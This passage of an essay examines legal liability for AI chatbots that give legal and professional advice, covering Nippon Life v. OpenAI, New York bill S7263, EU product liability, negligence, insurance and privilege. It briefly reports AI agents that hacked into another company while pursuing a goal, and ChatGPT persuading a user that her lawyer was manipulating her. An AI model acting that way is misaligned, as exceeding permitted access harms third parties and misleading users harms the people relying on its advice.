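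OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a research aid that advances access to justice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, objects that the company is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's legal usefulness but calls it a mere predictor of words. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a law textbook also helps people represent themselves without knowing or intending anything. But a textbook can't read a letter from somebody's lawyer and give an opinion on it, so the comparison is a weaker answer to the claim of practising without a licence.

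In its reply, Nippon put more weight on OpenAI's own conduct. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed its intent, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon also noted that OpenAI had described AI agents that hacked into another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI answered that persistence is not the same as desiring an outcome.

The interference claim looks weak, since OpenAI doesn't in any ordinary sense know about a contract when one of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users mentions it. The licensing claim fits the facts better, but Kalish notes that Nippon brought it under a statute from the 1800s aimed at unlicensed individuals. Nippon didn't use a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services. The statute it did use punishes unlicensed practice as contempt of court, which doesn't obviously entitle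 an opponent to damages. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

Dela Torre, who received the advice, is not a plaintiff, and National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) notes that she is not a defendant either. If ChatGPT misled her, the harm to her was losing her lawyers and spending more than a year on motions with little chance of success. A win for Nippon, the insurer, would give OpenAI a reason to be more careful, but Nippon would receive all the compensation. Dela Torre would lose a tool that she has defended in court as being for "individuals like me".

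### Licensing rules in England and New York

Nippon's licensing claim would probably fail in England, where the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only a few kinds of work, such as conducting litigation and speaking for someone in court, for authorised people. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice, even for money, although immigration advice has its own rules. A chatbot can therefore lawfully tell an English tenant whether to accept an offer. But an agent that filed and ran the tenant's claim might be conducting litigation, which is a crime without authorisation. A tenant who takes advice from an unregulated business, however, can't complain to the Legal Ombudsman.

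American states define legal practice much more broadly, and their definitions can cover software. Bayles describes *Janson v. LegalZoom*, in which a federal court in Missouri let customers sue over a service that filled in legal documents from their answers. The judge reasoned that using a computer program instead of pen and paper did not change what the company was selling.

A New York bill, S7263, would bar companies from letting their chatbots give any "substantive" response that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Users could sue the company for their losses, and also recover legal fees if the violation was wilful. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would be no defence.

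The bill covers many professions. A New York State Bar Association committee supported it in *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026) but worried about including fields such as engineering, architecture and interior design. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), still lists the articles of state law that govern engineers and architects. The operator of a chatbot that told a New York homeowner which beam to buy could therefore face a lawsuit.

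Oliver Roberts, a law professor, argues in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that a New York bill meant to stop chatbots from impersonating professionals is far too broad. Under the bill, a company could be liable even if its chatbot never claimed to be a professional. Roberts expects companies to respond by switching off anything close to legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* adds that the wording could stop licensed professionals from using AI in their work.

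Roberts also objects that the bill exempts developers who license their technology to others, and gives ChatGPT as an example. The bill does exempt those developers, so if a hardware shop built a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the shop would be liable and OpenAI would not. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it would be liable for ChatGPT's answers.

The bill may never become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that senators amended it on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, without a vote of the full Senate. Unless both houses pass it by the end of December, its supporters must start again in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul has also shown little support for broad rules of this kind. In November she vetoed a much milder bill that only required AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that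 would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), she called it inflexible and thought it might violate free-speech protections.

### When software counts as a product

People can often sue the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness, but in the United States it is still disputed whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2026, OpenAI argued in three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In a separate case in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the app's design but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed.

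The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The person harmed has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Companies can't use their terms to exclude this liability.

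However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes property and data that people use only for work. According to its preamble, purely financial loss should not by itself make a company liable. A tenant in Spain who lost a deposit through bad advice would therefore have no claim under it. A homeowner in France might have one if bad advice caused a ceiling to fall in, because that would damage the house or injure the people in it.

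The French homeowner would face another difficulty, because the preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea under the older directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

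An AI developer could argue that a wrong beam size is also just information. The homeowner could reply that software which recommends a beam without asking what rests on the wall has an unsafe design. This seems the better argument when the chatbot worked out the answer for one particular house, but the directive doesn't settle it. (The directive doesn't apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 likewise leaves out purely financial loss.)

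### Negligence and misleading advertising

The tenant's loss is purely financial, so negligence may offer a better route. English law has allowed claims for careless advice, even without a contract, since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963. The adviser must have taken on responsibility for the advice, and it must have been reasonable to rely on it. In that case a bank had given a reference "without responsibility", and those words defeated the claim. OpenAI's terms could have a similar effect, subject to the rules on fairness to consumers. The tenant would also have to prove that the company was careless, and a wrong answer alone doesn't prove this.

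Customers can more easily win a claim against a business whose chatbot misdescribes the business's services than against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Moffatt had good reason to think that the airline knew its own fares, but ChatGPT's users have less reason to think that OpenAI has taken responsibility for its answers about English housing law.

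Regulators can also act against a company for what it says about its product. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming that its service could replace a professional unless it had evidence. The Commission finalized the settlement order in early 2025.

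This deters false claims of expertise, which matter because laypeople can't test them. But a company can comply by toning down its advertising and still give bad advice. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. That case could show how far such laws reach beyond advertising.

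### Who has insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the person at fault can't pay. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's minimum terms restrict what solicitors' insurers may exclude, so a client in England should normally be covered even if the mistake began with an AI tool. American clients are less protected, because most states don't require lawyers to carry insurance.

Insurers have become wary of covering AI risks for other businesses. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, added optional exclusions for generative AI to its general liability forms, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. One reason for caution is that a single faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. But in 2025 Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at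 Lloyd's of London, for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes.

A business buys this cover to protect itself, and its customers benefit only if they have a valid claim against the business. A tenant who uses a public chatbot gets nothing from this cover. The homeowner's own policy may not help either, because home insurance usually excludes damage from faulty design or workmanship. Before removing a wall, the homeowner would do well to ask the insurer what it would pay for and whether it needs to see an engineer's calculations.

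### Firms that answer for their AI

Some law firms deliver their service largely through software but accept the same responsibility as any other firm. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield AI, the first firm in England built around AI. It helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system takes no step without the client's approval and is not allowed to suggest case law, where hallucinations are a particular danger. Named solicitors are accountable for the work, and the firm must carry insurance. In 2026 the SRA also authorised LawFairy, which uses fixed rules to assess visa cases.

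Garfield's clients still can't judge its legal work. But if it makes a mistake, they can sue the firm, and the smallest businesses can also complain to the ombudsman. Requiring clients' approval also meets the public's demand, in the Legal Services Board's research, for consent before any consequential step. But consent gives clients only limited protection when they don't know what they are giving up, so someone must also be answerable if the step is a mistake.

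Under the SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (17 August 2026), solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, because AI has no legal personality. They cannot defend themselves by blaming the tool. Solicitors also answer for the work of people they supervise, and firms must have systems to control the risks. The notice cites a 2025 case in which a solicitor and a barrister faced an application for costs and a referral to their regulators after false citations reached the court.

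The regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. That is very few for a profession of well over 100,000 people, but the figure includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

These rules protect people who hire a solicitor, including one who uses AI for most of the work. They don't apply to OpenAI or to a tenant's own use of ChatGPT. Authorised firms have also offered only narrow services so far, probably because it is easier to take responsibility for a service that handles one kind of case with known rules. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject would be much harder to authorise or insure.

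Japan's Attorney Act bars people who aren't lawyers from handling legal disputes for payment. In 2023 the Ministry of Justice published guidance on when AI tools for reviewing contracts comply with it, and the government now plans to loosen its rules on AI doing licensed work. Whether this helps laypeople will depend a good deal on whether anyone has to compensate them when the AI is wrong.

### What the other side may get to read

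A client can usually tell a solicitor about the weaknesses in their case without the other side finding out. This protection, called legal professional privilege, generally doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot, and sharing a solicitor's advice with one may mean the advice is no longer protected.

The SRA's notice quotes an immigration tribunal that in 2026 compared entering client letters into a tool like ChatGPT to placing them "on the internet in the public domain". This overstates the exposure, because other people can't simply look up what a user has typed. But the company that runs the tool may store the text or use it to improve its models, depending on its terms and the user's settings. The SRA warns that legal privilege could be lost permanently.

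American judges have disagreed about whether a person's exchanges with an AI are protected from disclosure in court. Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman accused of securities fraud, used Claude to prepare reports about the investigation into him. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the prosecution could see the reports, because Claude was not Heppner's lawyer and its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose data to others. Heppner later shared the reports with his attorney, but that did not protect them, according to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*.

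Bayles describes two rulings, in Michigan and Colorado, that reached the opposite result. In each case, a person was representing themselves, and the judge protected their chatbot material as work prepared for a lawsuit. The Michigan judge reasoned that chatbots are tools, not people, so using one doesn't reveal anything to an outsider. These rulings are reassuring for people without lawyers, but they don't bind other courts.

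Dela Torre's question about gaslighting now appears in a lawsuit filed by her opponent, the insurer Nippon. She has complained that Nippon demanded the login details for her account. It is unclear how the insurer learned what she had asked.

This creates a conflict for the tenant, who gets better answers by telling the chatbot more. A sensible compromise is to describe the facts neutrally and upload only documents the landlord already has, such as the tenancy agreement and the emails between them. A solicitor's opinion on the strength of the case is riskier to share because it could help the landlord a great deal. The people in JUSTICE's survey who pasted in their solicitor's emails could have asked the solicitor to explain them instead.

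### For and against strict licensing

Licensing has not always been strict. Kalish notes that an 1842 law in New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law. But in 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a document signed by an unlicensed agent, and said the licensing rule existed to protect people from the mistakes of "pretenders".

That reason still holds where people can't see the harm, since a tenant who never hears of the penalty will keep recommending the chatbot to friends. A general warning that answers may be inaccurate helps little. Licensed advisers also have reasons to give unwelcome advice. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people they can't do what they want. Dela Torre's lawyer correctly told her this, and ChatGPT persuaded her that he was manipulating her.

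The argument against strict licensing is that many people will never have a lawyer to use instead of a chatbot. A ban would barely affect someone who has a lawyer, but Lynn White might have lost her home without ChatGPT and Perplexity. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Bayles that licensing can also protect a profession's earnings, and that policymakers should consider people who would have no help at all without an imperfect tool. A ban would also be hard to enforce against models that people can run on their own computers.

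Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts replies that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". That is true of advice that leaves people worse off than no advice would, as some of the immigration advice in Escher and colleagues' test might have done. The objection is much less persuasive when a chatbot tells a tenant about free dispute resolution. Strict rules therefore make most sense where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, as with an immigration application or a load-bearing wall, and least sense for general information that people can easily check.

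Lawmakers could also allow the advice but require the company to pay when the chatbot is wrong. A similar liability rule protected buyers well in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, and Utah has gone part of the way by barring Nolla from excluding liability for harm. Companies would often object that the user had left out a vital fact, and they would sometimes be right, but liability would give them a strong reason to make the chatbot ask for it first.

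The cost of insuring an answer would depend on the kind of question. If 5% of answers caused a loss, covering the tenant's minimum penalty of £1,200 would cost an insurer about £60 per case before expenses. At the same error rate, covering a £20,000 mistake about the homeowner's wall would cost about £1,000, more than twice what a structural engineer charges to visit the house.
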